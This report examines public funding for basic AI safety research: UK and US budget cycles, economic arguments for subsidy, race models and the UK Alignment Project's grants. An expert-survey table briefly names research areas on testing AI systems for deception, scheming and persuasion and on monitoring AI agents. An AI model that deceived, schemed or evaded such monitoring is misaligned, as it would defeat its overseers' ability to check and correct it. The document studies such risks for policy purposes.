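# Public funding for basic AI safety research, and how elections and budget cycles shape it

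## What counts as a subsidy for basic AI safety research

Public funding for basic AI safety research is the money, staff and equipment that governments put into understanding how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. It is a recent branch of science policy. The British government founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. In Canada, the research organisation CIFAR runs the research programme of the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Companies still do more than governments. The leading AI developers carry out most of the safety research on the largest models, according to *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, a programme page of the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences.

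Basic research is only one of many things governments fund as "AI safety". How much elections and budgets affect its funding depends a good deal on what one counts as a subsidy.

### Alignment, basic research and their neighbours

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as their designers and users intend. *The Alignment Project*, the UK AI Security Institute's notice for an international research fund, divides the problem into two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, and how to design systems that do not attempt them.

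The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international handbook for measuring research and development (R&D), defines basic research as work done to gain understanding "without any particular application or use in view". It includes both pure basic research, which nobody is trying to apply, and oriented basic research, which researchers expect to provide a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems. Work that aims at saving energy in general, with no specific use in view, is oriented. So is the work of a mathematician who wants to make AI safer and asks when a weaker judge can reliably check a stronger system's arguments, but has no product in mind. Basic research in this field is nearly always oriented, and a strict reading of the manual's definition would exclude nearly all alignment research because the people who do it want safer AI systems.

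Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses knowledge to make or improve a product or process. The OECD suggests telling the types apart by asking how far off the usable results are and how many fields might use them. Finding out why neural networks learn goals that their trainers did not intend is basic research, because usable results are far off and many fields might use them. Finding a way to stop one company's customer-service assistant from inventing refund policies is applied research, and turning that method into a working product is experimental development.

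Testing finished models, for instance to find out whether they will help someone make a weapon, often shares a budget with all this. The OECD excludes routine tests from R&D "even if undertaken by R&D personnel". NCSES's *Definitions of Research and Development*, a compilation by a US statistical agency, includes an accounting rule that leaves out the routine testing of products in commercial production. Inventing a new test does count as research. The OECD's comparison is that investigating new ways to measure temperature is research, while keeping daily temperature records is not. Much of the testing of advanced AI models is far from routine and probably qualifies as research, but it is usually applied rather than basic research because the testers want to know something practical about a particular model.

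Standards committees turn existing knowledge into agreed rules for developers and buyers. Their work requires research when nobody yet knows how to measure the property in question. Otherwise it adds little new knowledge, and the OECD explicitly excludes routine compliance and enforcement from its definition of R&D.

Cybersecurity protects computer systems from intruders, including those who use AI. The OECD counts the creation of original encryption or security techniques as R&D, but not the use of standard ones. Even the original work is often not alignment research, because it addresses threats from attackers rather than from AI systems that depart from their designers' intentions.

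### The forms a subsidy takes

A subsidy is public money or public resources that lower the cost of research to those who do it. It can take several forms:

- Grants go to outside researchers, who usually propose their own projects. The recipient owes the funder a serious attempt and a report, and need not deliver a particular result.
- In-house research means that the government employs the researchers itself.
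- Contracts pay for a specified piece of work. A government that buys a ready-made test at the market price is simply a customer. One that pays a laboratory to find out whether a method works at all is subsidising research.
- Computing time lets researchers run experiments on machines they could not afford. It is a subsidy when the state owns the machine or pays the bill.
- Prizes pay only for success, so researchers carry the cost of failure. They suit problems where a judge can recognise a solution.
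- Tax relief lowers the tax bill of a firm that does research. The OECD counts it as public support, but the firm chooses the project.

Private gifts do not count as subsidies, even when they fund identical research. Schmidt Sciences, for example, supports what it calls "basic technical research" on AI risks, but its money is private (leaving aside any tax relief donors get).

The size of a subsidy also differs from its additionality, which is the research that would not have happened without it. If a government gives £1 million to a team that a foundation was about to fund, the subsidy is £1 million but the additionality may be close to zero. The UK AI Security Institute, on its *Grants* page, asks applicants to its Challenge Fund for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants have an incentive to claim that their research qualifies, and nobody can observe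 what they would have done without the grant.

The subsidy may also have benefits the funder did not intend. One is a capability spillover, the part of a safety result that also makes AI systems more powerful. For example, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model a better product.

### How the money reaches a researcher

In the United States, public funding starts with an authorisation, a law that permits a programme. Saturno and Lynch (2023), in *The Appropriations Process*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, stress that an authorisation provides no money and that Congress need not fund everything it authorises. The money comes from an appropriation, a separate law that lets an agency commit funds. Most appropriations last for one fiscal year, from 1 October to 30 September, although Congress can make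 money available for several years or until an agency has spent it. The agency then makes an award, which commits the government to pay, and the payments follow as the work proceeds. A cut in appropriations can therefore take a while to reduce the payments a laboratory receives.

Congress usually appropriates a lump sum for a whole account. Its committees say in accompanying reports how they want agencies to spend it, and agencies tend to comply, though most of these instructions are not binding. A programme as small as alignment research may depend on a sentence in a committee report, or on an agency's discretion.

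When Congress has not passed a full budget by 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's rate. Most of these laws forbid agencies to start new programmes. Congress needs them in most years. Between fiscal year 1977 and the publication of Saturno and Lynch's guide, it finished all its regular spending bills on time only four times, most recently for fiscal year 1997.

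In the United Kingdom, the Treasury uses a spending review to set departmental budgets for several years at once, after departments have submitted bids and Treasury officials have challenged them. A review has no legal basis. *What is a spending review?*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes it as a statement of intent that gains real force only through the "estimates" that Parliament approves each year. The annual Budget deals with tax and total spending and can change the plans between reviews. Each department divides its allocation among its programmes and bodies, including the AI Security Institute (AISI), which make the awards. Payment can be slow here too. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, grant-holders normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones, so a research group has to cover its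 costs first.

The House of Commons approves all this spending but has little influence over it. A British programme depends mainly on ministers and the Treasury, whereas an American one also needs the approval of the appropriations committees in both chambers of Congress.

In principle, the British system gives research more certainty. In its December 2024 explainer, *What is a Spending Review?*, the government promised to set day-to-day budgets for three years and capital (investment) budgets for five, with a new review every two years. HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30. Most research funding comes from capital budgets, because the Treasury's budgeting rules follow the national accounts in treating R&D as an investment.

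In practice, the funding is less certain. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, a research institute, pointed out that the 2025 review was the first multi-year one since 2021 and the first outside a pandemic since 2015. Its *Spending Review briefing* (2025) adds that the next review, in 2027, will revisit the plans for 2028-29. Ministers have already reopened the settlement. LBC's *Healey tells ministers to prepare to make cuts* reports that in July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his chancellor, John Healey, told departments to pay for new priorities out of existing budgets. In the October Budget, according to LBC's *Healey warns of more ‘hard decisions’ and departmental spending cuts*, Healey asked departments to reduce their capital budgets by 1% each between 2027-28 and 2029-30 to help pay for defence. The cut is small and may not affect research, but it falls on money that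 departments had reason to think was settled.

### Research time and political time

Research grants in both countries commonly run for three to five years, and a doctorate takes about as long or longer. Most election and budget cycles are shorter.

| | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | Financial year from 1 April | Fiscal year from 1 October |
| Multi-year plan | Day-to-day budgets for three years, capital for five, with a review every two | A congressional budget resolution covering at least five years, without the force of law |
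| Electoral term | Up to five years for the House of Commons | Two years for the House, four for the president, six for senators |

A four-year project that began in Britain on 1 April 2026 will run through four financial years, the 2027 spending review, another review in 2029 if the government keeps to its timetable, and a general election that must come by August 2029. A four-year American project starting on 1 October 2026 needs money in four fiscal years and spans the 2026 congressional elections and the 2028 congressional and presidential elections.

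The American project's exposure to budget cycles depends on how the agency pays for it. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of university computer science, commits the full sum for some grants at the start. It pays others in yearly instalments, and only these need a new appropriation each year.

### Level, volatility and composition

Politics can change three things about research funding, and people often confuse them. The first is the level, which is how much a government spends. For example, a new government changes the level if it raises spending on alignment research from £20 million a year to £30 million.

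Volatility is how much a funder's spending varies from year to year. Two agencies might each spend £80 million over four years, one spending £20 million every year and the other £35 million, £5 million, £30 million and £10 million. Both average £20 million a year, but the second may have to cut projects short in its lean years, and the researchers it loses may not come back.

Composition is the mix of research that the money funds. Suppose an agency spends £20 million a year, and ministers shift its emphasis from theory to tools for hospitals, cutting theory's share from half to a tenth. Basic research then loses £8 million a year, even though the agency's total spending stays the same from year to year.

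Evidence about one of these does not prove anything about the others. A political budget cycle is a regular change in public spending caused by an approaching election. Finding that research budgets rise before elections would be evidence about the level and volatility of funding, but it would not show whether the extra money went to theory. Economic-outcome framing means justifying research by the growth, jobs, adoption or competitiveness it is expected to bring. A minister who uses this framing may be shifting the composition of funding towards quick returns, protecting its level by making the argument the Treasury prefers, or both.

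### Three hard cases

A single institute can support both model testing and theory. AISI, for example, tests models and funds work on alignment. The OECD accepts that the same people in the same unit may do basic research, applied research and development, and recommends classifying each project separately. Suppose an institute has 100 researchers who together spend 60% of their time on routine testing, 30% on devising new tests and 10% on theory. All 100 salaries appear in the "AI safety" budget, but only about 40 salaries' worth of that money funds R&D, including about ten for basic research. This calculation requires internal records of who did what, which outsiders seldom see. Some projects also change category, as when a routine test reveals strange behaviour and someone spends the next year explaining it.

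A grant for AI safety in hospitals is plainly a subsidy and plainly about safety, but whether it funds basic research depends on the project rather than the title of the scheme. AISI's first grant scheme, for systemic safety, funded 20 projects on risks from AI in settings such as healthcare, financial markets and energy grids. If the researchers want to reduce errors in one hospital's triage software, the work is applied, and the errors may have more to do with poor data than with alignment. A project that uses hospital records to study why AI systems in general fail when conditions differ from their training may well be oriented basic research.

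The Alignment Project is a government fund that AI companies partly pay for. It has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, and its backers include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as well as public bodies and philanthropists, according to the fund's website, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. Only the public money is a subsidy. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, an article on a commercial grants website, puts OpenAI's commitment at about £5.6 million. If that is right and the total includes the whole sum, OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the £27 million. Some of the public money is Canadian, including up to $1 million that CIFAR announced from the Canadian AI Safety Institute for research in Canada. Company money can also affect which research is funded, since the application guidance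 allows each funder to score proposals by its own criteria. The fund's additionality is unclear, because the total would be the same whether the public contribution drew in company money that would otherwise have gone elsewhere or the companies had planned to spend it on alignment anyway.

### Why headline budgets overstate basic research

Suppose a hypothetical government announces £100 million for AI safety over four years. It spends £40 million on testing, £20 million on cyber defence, £15 million on standards and administration, and £10 million on the safe use of AI in hospitals and banks. If half of the remaining £15 million, which goes to alignment research, funds basic work, basic research gets £7.5 million, or less than £2 million a year. Real safety funding is also spread across different kinds of work. AISI's Challenge Fund, for example, covers cyberattack and misuse. Even the Alignment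 Project's selection criteria include whether a proposal is "actionable", with tangible outputs, a route to impact and some thought for the needs of industry or regulators. Basic research can meet these criteria, though less easily than applied research.

The headline sum may also exceed the public money spent, whatever that money is spent on. In the United States, an authorised amount is only a ceiling until Congress appropriates the money. In a joint fund, the total may include private cash, or computing credits that cost the donor less than their list price.

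Counts of AI safety funding can also be too low. The Alignment Project's notice lists cognitive science, learning theory and information theory as possible sources of progress, and science agencies fund all of these without calling them AI safety. A mathematician on an ordinary university grant may prove something that alignment researchers later depend on, and no AI safety budget will include the cost.

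## The case for subsidy and its critics

Companies already do most of the safety research on the largest AI models, so a government needs a reason to pay for more. The usual reason is economic. A company cannot fully own the knowledge its research produces, and unsafe AI can harm people who had no part in building it. A company that weighs only its own costs and profits will therefore do less safety research than society would want. Supporters of subsidy conclude that the state should make up the difference, but critics dispute every step of this argument.

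### Knowledge is hard to own

The economist Richard Nelson set out the first part of the argument in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959). Nobody can predict where the results of basic research will prove useful, and they often help firms or industries other than the one that paid. A firm that counts only its own profits ignores those benefits and does too little research. Kenneth Arrow added in 1962 that knowledge is hard to sell, because a buyer cannot judge an idea's value before hearing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Charging for knowledge is also wasteful, since an extra user costs almost nothing. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can easily be kept from using it.

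If a mathematician publishes a proof that a weak judge can reliably check a stronger system's arguments, every AI developer can use it, including those that didn't help fund it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insurance for AI developers, applies the same reasoning to exploratory safety research. The benefits of this research spill over to others and its costs come at the start, so the market probably supplies too little of it, and the paper calls public grants essential.

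However, firms do pay for some basic research. They can profit by keeping a result secret or using it before rivals catch up, and they need scientists who understand what others publish. Some safety research has also paid off commercially. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, came partly out of safety research and became a standard step in building chatbots. But most of these rewards depend on the result improving a product. A firm that proved a popular safety method cannot work might earn nothing from the proof, even if it saved every developer from a mistake.

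### Outsiders bear part of the harm

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer the psychological and social harm, so the company behind the system may have too little reason to pay for research that would prevent it.

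AI companies also put each other at risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys what all three stood to gain, but each company weighs only its own loss. Gan leaves out losses to the rest of the world, which would strengthen the case for caution, and customers' gains from faster progress, which would weaken it.

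The best objection to subsidy is that unsafe products also cost companies money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

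The supplier has weaker incentives to invest in safety because its work benefits every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit when it negotiates fees with each one. In this model it may therefore spend too little, even though in practice it is the company best placed to do basic research on its own AI model. Tsoy's results also apply only to fairly small errors that more training data can reduce. They exclude catastrophic risks, for which customers cannot punish a company in time.

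### Do firms do too little?

Competition may weaken the incentive further, since a company that spends heavily on reducing risk can lose ground to faster rivals. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of this. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind drove them towards the unsafe option. A game between individuals is only weak evidence about companies, which have boards, lawyers and reputations to consider.

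In Gan's race model, rivalry causes most of the problem. The racing companies get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. In the baseline scenario, a race at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Removing the contest for commercial leadership before the externality eliminates over 90% of the difference in risk between racing and coordination, but the average over both orders of removal is 65%. Gan also chose the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce an assumed level of racing, so the contest's large role partly reflects that assumption.

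If rivalry between developers is the main problem, paying for research does not remove it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as they can develop AI. Subsidised research could make a race less dangerous, but the model gives little reason to expect it to end one.

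### What a subsidy buys

Suppose a research project costs £1 million. It is worth £5 million to society, including £0.4 million to the firm that would carry it out. The firm would lose £0.6 million, so it does not do the project, and society misses a net gain of £4 million. A subsidy of £0.6 million would let the firm break even, which we assume is enough for it to go ahead. Tax relief covering half the cost would not change the firm's decision, because it would still lose £0.1 million.

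Now suppose the firm expects to make £1.1 million from the project, perhaps because the results would improve its product. It would do the work without help, so the same £0.6 million subsidy has no additionality. Society gets the research it would have got anyway, and taxpayers have given the firm's owners £0.6 million.

A funder seldom knows whether a firm would have gone ahead without a grant. If it pays £0.6 million towards each of ten projects and four would have gone ahead anyway, it spends £6 million on six extra projects, or £1 million each. If nine would have gone ahead anyway, it spends £6 million to get one extra project worth £5 million. Society may still benefit overall, since most of the £6 million has only been transferred to firms, but few finance ministries would judge the spending that way. Real cases are less clear-cut, because a grant may only make a project larger or bring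 it forward by a year.

### Why the state should pay

A market failure does not mean the government would do better. Officials may choose the wrong projects, and taxes have economic costs.

Another problem is that most of the benefits of basic safety research would go to people in other countries. Britain produces roughly a thirtieth of the world's output. If it also gets a thirtieth of the £4.6 million that the project is worth to people outside the firm, its share is about £150,000, or a quarter of the subsidy. Britain would gain by paying alone only if the benefit to people outside the firm exceeded £18 million. Governments therefore have the same reason as companies to let others pay.

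Supporters of subsidy can reasonably reply that research that even slightly reduced the chance of a catastrophe could be worth far more than £18 million. Countries can also share the cost, as Britain and Canada do in the Alignment Project. Even if other countries get the results for free, a government that funds research gains expertise it needs to regulate AI.

### Who else pays

The argument for subsidy also assumes that nobody else will pay, but companies do fund some outside research. OpenAI's £5.6 million for the Alignment Project, which Business Today dates to February 2026, is an example. In its announcement, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company said that the leading developers are best placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power. It wants outsiders to pursue theoretical ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's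 roadmap". It also wants a body of independent work to fall back on if today's main methods stop working as AI improves.

OpenAI, a leading AI company, supports the case for subsidy by acknowledging that some useful research does not fit companies' plans, but it weakens that case by having paid for such research anyway. OpenAI also says its money increases the number of vetted projects the fund can support. That is plausible, since UK AISI received over 800 applications, far more than it funded. At the fund's average of about £450,000 per project, OpenAI's contribution would pay for about twelve.

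Philanthropists now spend much more. Resolution, a non-profit that works on alignment theory and related experiments, has a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) dates the announcement to July 2026, a month after Resolution's founding.

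The grant is part of a rapid expansion. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with over $1 billion expected in 2026. Some of this money clearly pays for basic research, though not all of it does. An initial $10 million, approved 12 days after the first conversation, will help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

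In late 2026, it is hard to argue that nobody else will pay for alignment theory. A government that funds a strong team may only be replacing money that a foundation would have given. People may also be scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its own work and thinks there are more promising projects than people to do them. Resolution pays well above academic and non-profit salaries and has recruited researchers from AISI's alignment team. Another large public grant might mostly raise pay for the same few researchers, while funding doctorates would probably add to their number.

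But philanthropy has weaknesses that public money could offset. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, so one foundation's change of mind could put the organisation at risk. Resolution expects that it may also get money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. If so, the budget for checking AI companies' work would depend on those companies' success. Philanthropic spending can also be volatile. Coefficient Giving committed more in August 2026 alone than in all of 2025, and it has no obligation to continue.

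### Capability spillover

The example above is based on the assumption that the research is good for society. If the research also helps make AI more capable, a subsidy might also speed up the developments that make safety research necessary. How much this matters depends on how much the research adds to AI capabilities.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a body that helps rival AI companies cooperate, charges them for the extra risk this creates, and spends the proceeds on alignment research. In the model, part of each pound spent speeds up safety learning, and the rest speeds up AI development. The fund succeeds if safety learning reaches the necessary level before the leading company finds it worthwhile to release a dangerous system. This result is also relevant to public funding, because the effect of the spending does not depend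 on where the money comes from.

Let *ρ* be the degree of spillover, from 0 (the work helps only safety) to 1 (it helps only capability). Let *A* be the contribution to success of a pound with no spillover, and *B* the setback from a pound that all goes to capability. More money helps only if *A*(1 − *ρ*) is greater than *Bρ*, so the critical level of spillover is

*ρ*\* = *A* / (*A* + *B*).

If *A* and *B* are equal, the critical level of *ρ* is 0.5. Success then requires twice as much money when *ρ* is 0.25 as when it is zero, and five times as much when *ρ* is 0.4. At 0.5 or above, no amount of money is enough. If a leaked pound does three times as much harm as a safe pound does good, the critical level falls to 0.25.

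This version of the model assumes that safety learning has always proceeded at its current rate. Kapelko also considers a stricter version in which learning was slower at first. In that version, any spillover at all eventually makes extra money counterproductive, because once the budget is very large, quadrupling it roughly halves the time needed for safety but cuts the time available to about a quarter.

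These results depend on the strong assumptions that spillover grows in proportion to spending and that the funder can measure it for each project. Kapelko proposes measuring it by how closely the work tracks the general ability that underlies models' scores on standard tests. That might be possible for a new training method, but not for a theorem, which produces no test scores. Kapelko also concedes that there is no agreed way to tell which interpretability research (work on how models function internally) mainly helps safety. The model gives a reason to worry about a threshold but does not show where it is.

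*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds a different effect of spillover. In its model, a regulator decides how one company divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers. The regulator must limit both the delay to new models and the loss of service to customers. If safety research also improves capability, a given safety share causes less delay and less loss of service, so the regulator can set a larger share within the same limits. In one of Gan's main cases, failing to anticipate this raises the risk of catastrophe by up to 5.9 percentage points compared with the best informed choice. Uncertainty about the other properties of safety research adds almost nothing to the risk. The result assumes a regulator that can hold back development, which no grant-making body can do.

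Companies have the strongest reason to fund safety research that improves their products, so a subsidy for that research is the most likely both to pay for work they would have funded anyway and to speed up AI development. Research with little commercial value looks better on both counts, but companies may be slow to adopt a safety method that doesn't improve their products.

### Liability, regulation and required computing shares

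Governments have other ways to get more safety research, and most of them cost taxpayers less.

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to find out how to prevent that harm. Officials do not have to choose the research projects. Liability works best when victims can trace the harm to a company that can afford to compensate them, and no company could afford to after a large enough catastrophe. It also does little to stop rivals from benefiting from a discovery that another company paid for.

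Fines and taxes have similar limits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies may treat a tax as a cost of doing business, which is especially worrying if the harm is irreversible. Compulsory insurance might do more to encourage research, because an insurer that covers several developers would gain from a discovery that makes all of them safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests it as an unconventional way to increase exploratory research.

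Regulation can require a minimum level of safety without subsidies. In Tsoy's model, audits and fines increase spending on safety, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies increase both safety spending and profits, at the taxpayer's expense. Tsoy suggests recovering part of a subsidy to the model supplier by taxing the companies that benefit. The model assumes perfect enforcement, but regulators can only enforce a standard that somebody knows how to test. Nobody yet knows how to do this for the hardest alignment problems, so basic research would have to come first.

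A government could also require AI companies to devote a fixed share of their computing power to safety research. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2023, Gan recounts, when it pledged 20% of the computing power it had then secured to aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Such a rule could provide far more computing power than any grant programme, and it would not need new public money every year.

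Subsidy may not be enough by itself. In Gan's race model, requiring every company to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%, while coordinating on a slower pace reduces it to 4.1%. Raising the safety share helps less partly because Gan assumes diminishing returns, so that five times as much computing power makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan presents it as a scenario rather than an estimate.

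The timing of safety work also matters. In Gan's single-company model, using most of the extra safety computing power early reduces the risk from 75% to 51%, because the early work protects against everything that follows. A constant share with the same cost to customers reduces the risk only to about 58%.

A required share would be hard to enforce, because a company can relabel capability research as safety research and outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. Companies would also choose the projects and would probably favour those that help with their next model, so the rule might produce much applied safety research but little theory. Grants to outside researchers have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

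Subsidising developers is riskier. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that divide their spending between safety and performance, and examine the effect of making computing power cheaper for one of them. The subsidy often improves safety if that developer cares much more about safety than its rivals, but can often reduce it if the developer cares only somewhat more. A government would therefore have to judge how much each applicant cares about safety, and applicants would have reason to exaggerate.

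### What experts would fund

A government that accepts the case for subsidy still has to decide which research to fund. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to compare 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. They invited 515 researchers, mainly people who had written key publications in each area, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of those who gave their background worked in universities, and most of the others worked in companies or non-profits. Only one gave a government body as their main employer.

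Respondents rated how strongly they agreed with two statements about each area they knew, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to give each area a "promise" score out of 25.

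The table shows the five highest-ranked areas, followed by three that involve deeper questions about how models work or how to align them.

| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
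| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.2 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.1 |
| Understanding how language models reason, and its limits | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) | 17.5 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.8 |
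| Building up oversight from many copies of a weaker model | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) | 12.9 |

In O'Brien and colleagues' survey, testing and monitoring were rated highest, while traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom. Taken at face value, this is evidence against giving priority to basic research. But the exact order means little, because different people rated different areas and some of the top scores rest on three or four ratings. If one respondent had given the top area a 4 for importance instead of a 5, it would have come third. O'Brien and colleagues also set a minimum average of 4 for both importance and tractability for their list of the 15 most promising areas, but two areas on it fall short on tractability. They advise readers to treat the results as directional.

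The tractability question affects basic research more than the small sample does. Two years is shorter than a doctorate, and basic research often produces nothing measurable until late. An area that needs ten years of work will score low even if everyone agrees that it would succeed. The study of how language models reason received the maximum score for importance but came twelfth overall because its tractability score was lower. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their definition disadvantages slow or expensive research.

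There is still a good argument for asking the question this way. A funder with $10 million needs to know what that sum would achieve, and if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, results that take ten years will come too late. The time limit also doesn't explain all the low scores. Respondents judged traditional machine-learning theory less important as well, because they thought it had less direct bearing on severe harms. Several areas with low tractability scores, such as controlling access to models, are practical security engineering rather than theory.

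Ten million dollars also looks small now. Resolution's grant is sixteen times as large, and Resolution is betting that AI systems can now do enough of the theoretical work to speed it up considerably. The respondents gave their ratings before either development, so they may have underestimated what money could achieve in theoretical research. For areas the respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million, O'Brien and colleagues suggest larger research programmes lasting several years.

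## Grant programmes for alignment and safety research

Few government grant programmes have AI safety as their main purpose. AISI has run three, the US NSF ran one with philanthropic partners, and CIFAR runs one for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. AISI's Alignment Project is the largest of the five and the most clearly devoted to alignment. Most grants from these programmes are much smaller and shorter than the multi-year programmes that O'Brien and colleagues suggested for the hardest problems.

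### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with over £15 million. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the founding backers included two other British public bodies: UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of university research, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for high-risk projects. The other backers were the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund.

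The government invited others to join, and six had done so by February 2026: OpenAI, Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £12 million in additional money and a new total of £27 million.

The £15 million (about $20 million) announced at the launch of the UK's AI alignment project was a lot of money for the field in 2025. *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder of such work and is also Transformer's main funder.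 The $12 million covers a much narrower category than Coefficient Giving's own total for 2024.

Besides grants, the Alignment Project offered up to £5 million in AWS cloud computing credits, and private backers offered venture capital to start-ups. Universities and non-profits normally receive grants. Companies may have to sell equity instead, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). British subsidy law is one obstacle to giving companies grants. An organisation that sells goods or services in a market may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in small public grants over three financial years. This limit does not apply to a university doing fundamental research without commercial sales.

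### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply if an eligible organisation employed them, and the UK AI Security Institute offered to help independent researchers find a host. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget.

The AI Security Institute's own researchers assessed the quality of more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The timetable in the institute's *How to apply* left one week between the 10 September deadline and the first results, which is a short time to judge several hundred research ideas.

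AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and gave each applicant about four weeks to develop a full application with a "research sponsor", an AISI researcher who advised on methods, risks and budget. The sponsor could not sit on the panel that assessed the final version, because AISI didn't want sponsors championing their own applicants. A selection board made the final decision. In February 2026 the fund announced 60 awards, about one for every 13 applicants. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

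Proposals had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. The AI Security Institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between immediate and long-term effects. But when asked which criteria mattered most, it said the proposals most likely to be shortlisted would clearly show relevance, feasibility and practical impact, as well as being sound and new. That probably favours theorists who can explain what their proofs would be useful for.

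The fund's advisers value theoretical research. On the AI Security Institute's website for the project, Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, and Andrea Lincoln, who works on the theory of computing, endorsed the search for "provable guarantees" of alignment. The institute's *Our priority research areas* groups the research questions by academic discipline and orders them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

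### Four to six months

AISI, a British government institute set up to tackle a long-term scientific problem, recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months. The recommended length for the Alignment Project as a whole was six to 24 months. Neither was a strict limit, but both were shorter than the three to five years common for university research grants.

The AI Security Institute gave no reason for the shorter period, but the financial year may be part of the explanation. AISI planned to announce its decisions in November 2025 and wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing an agreement. A four-month project beginning in early December would finish around the end of the financial year on 31 March. AISI also said that applicants could ask for a later start, such as March 2026, if they needed "to align with a future financial year". This evidence is only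 circumstantial, and a six-month project would have run past the year end anyway.

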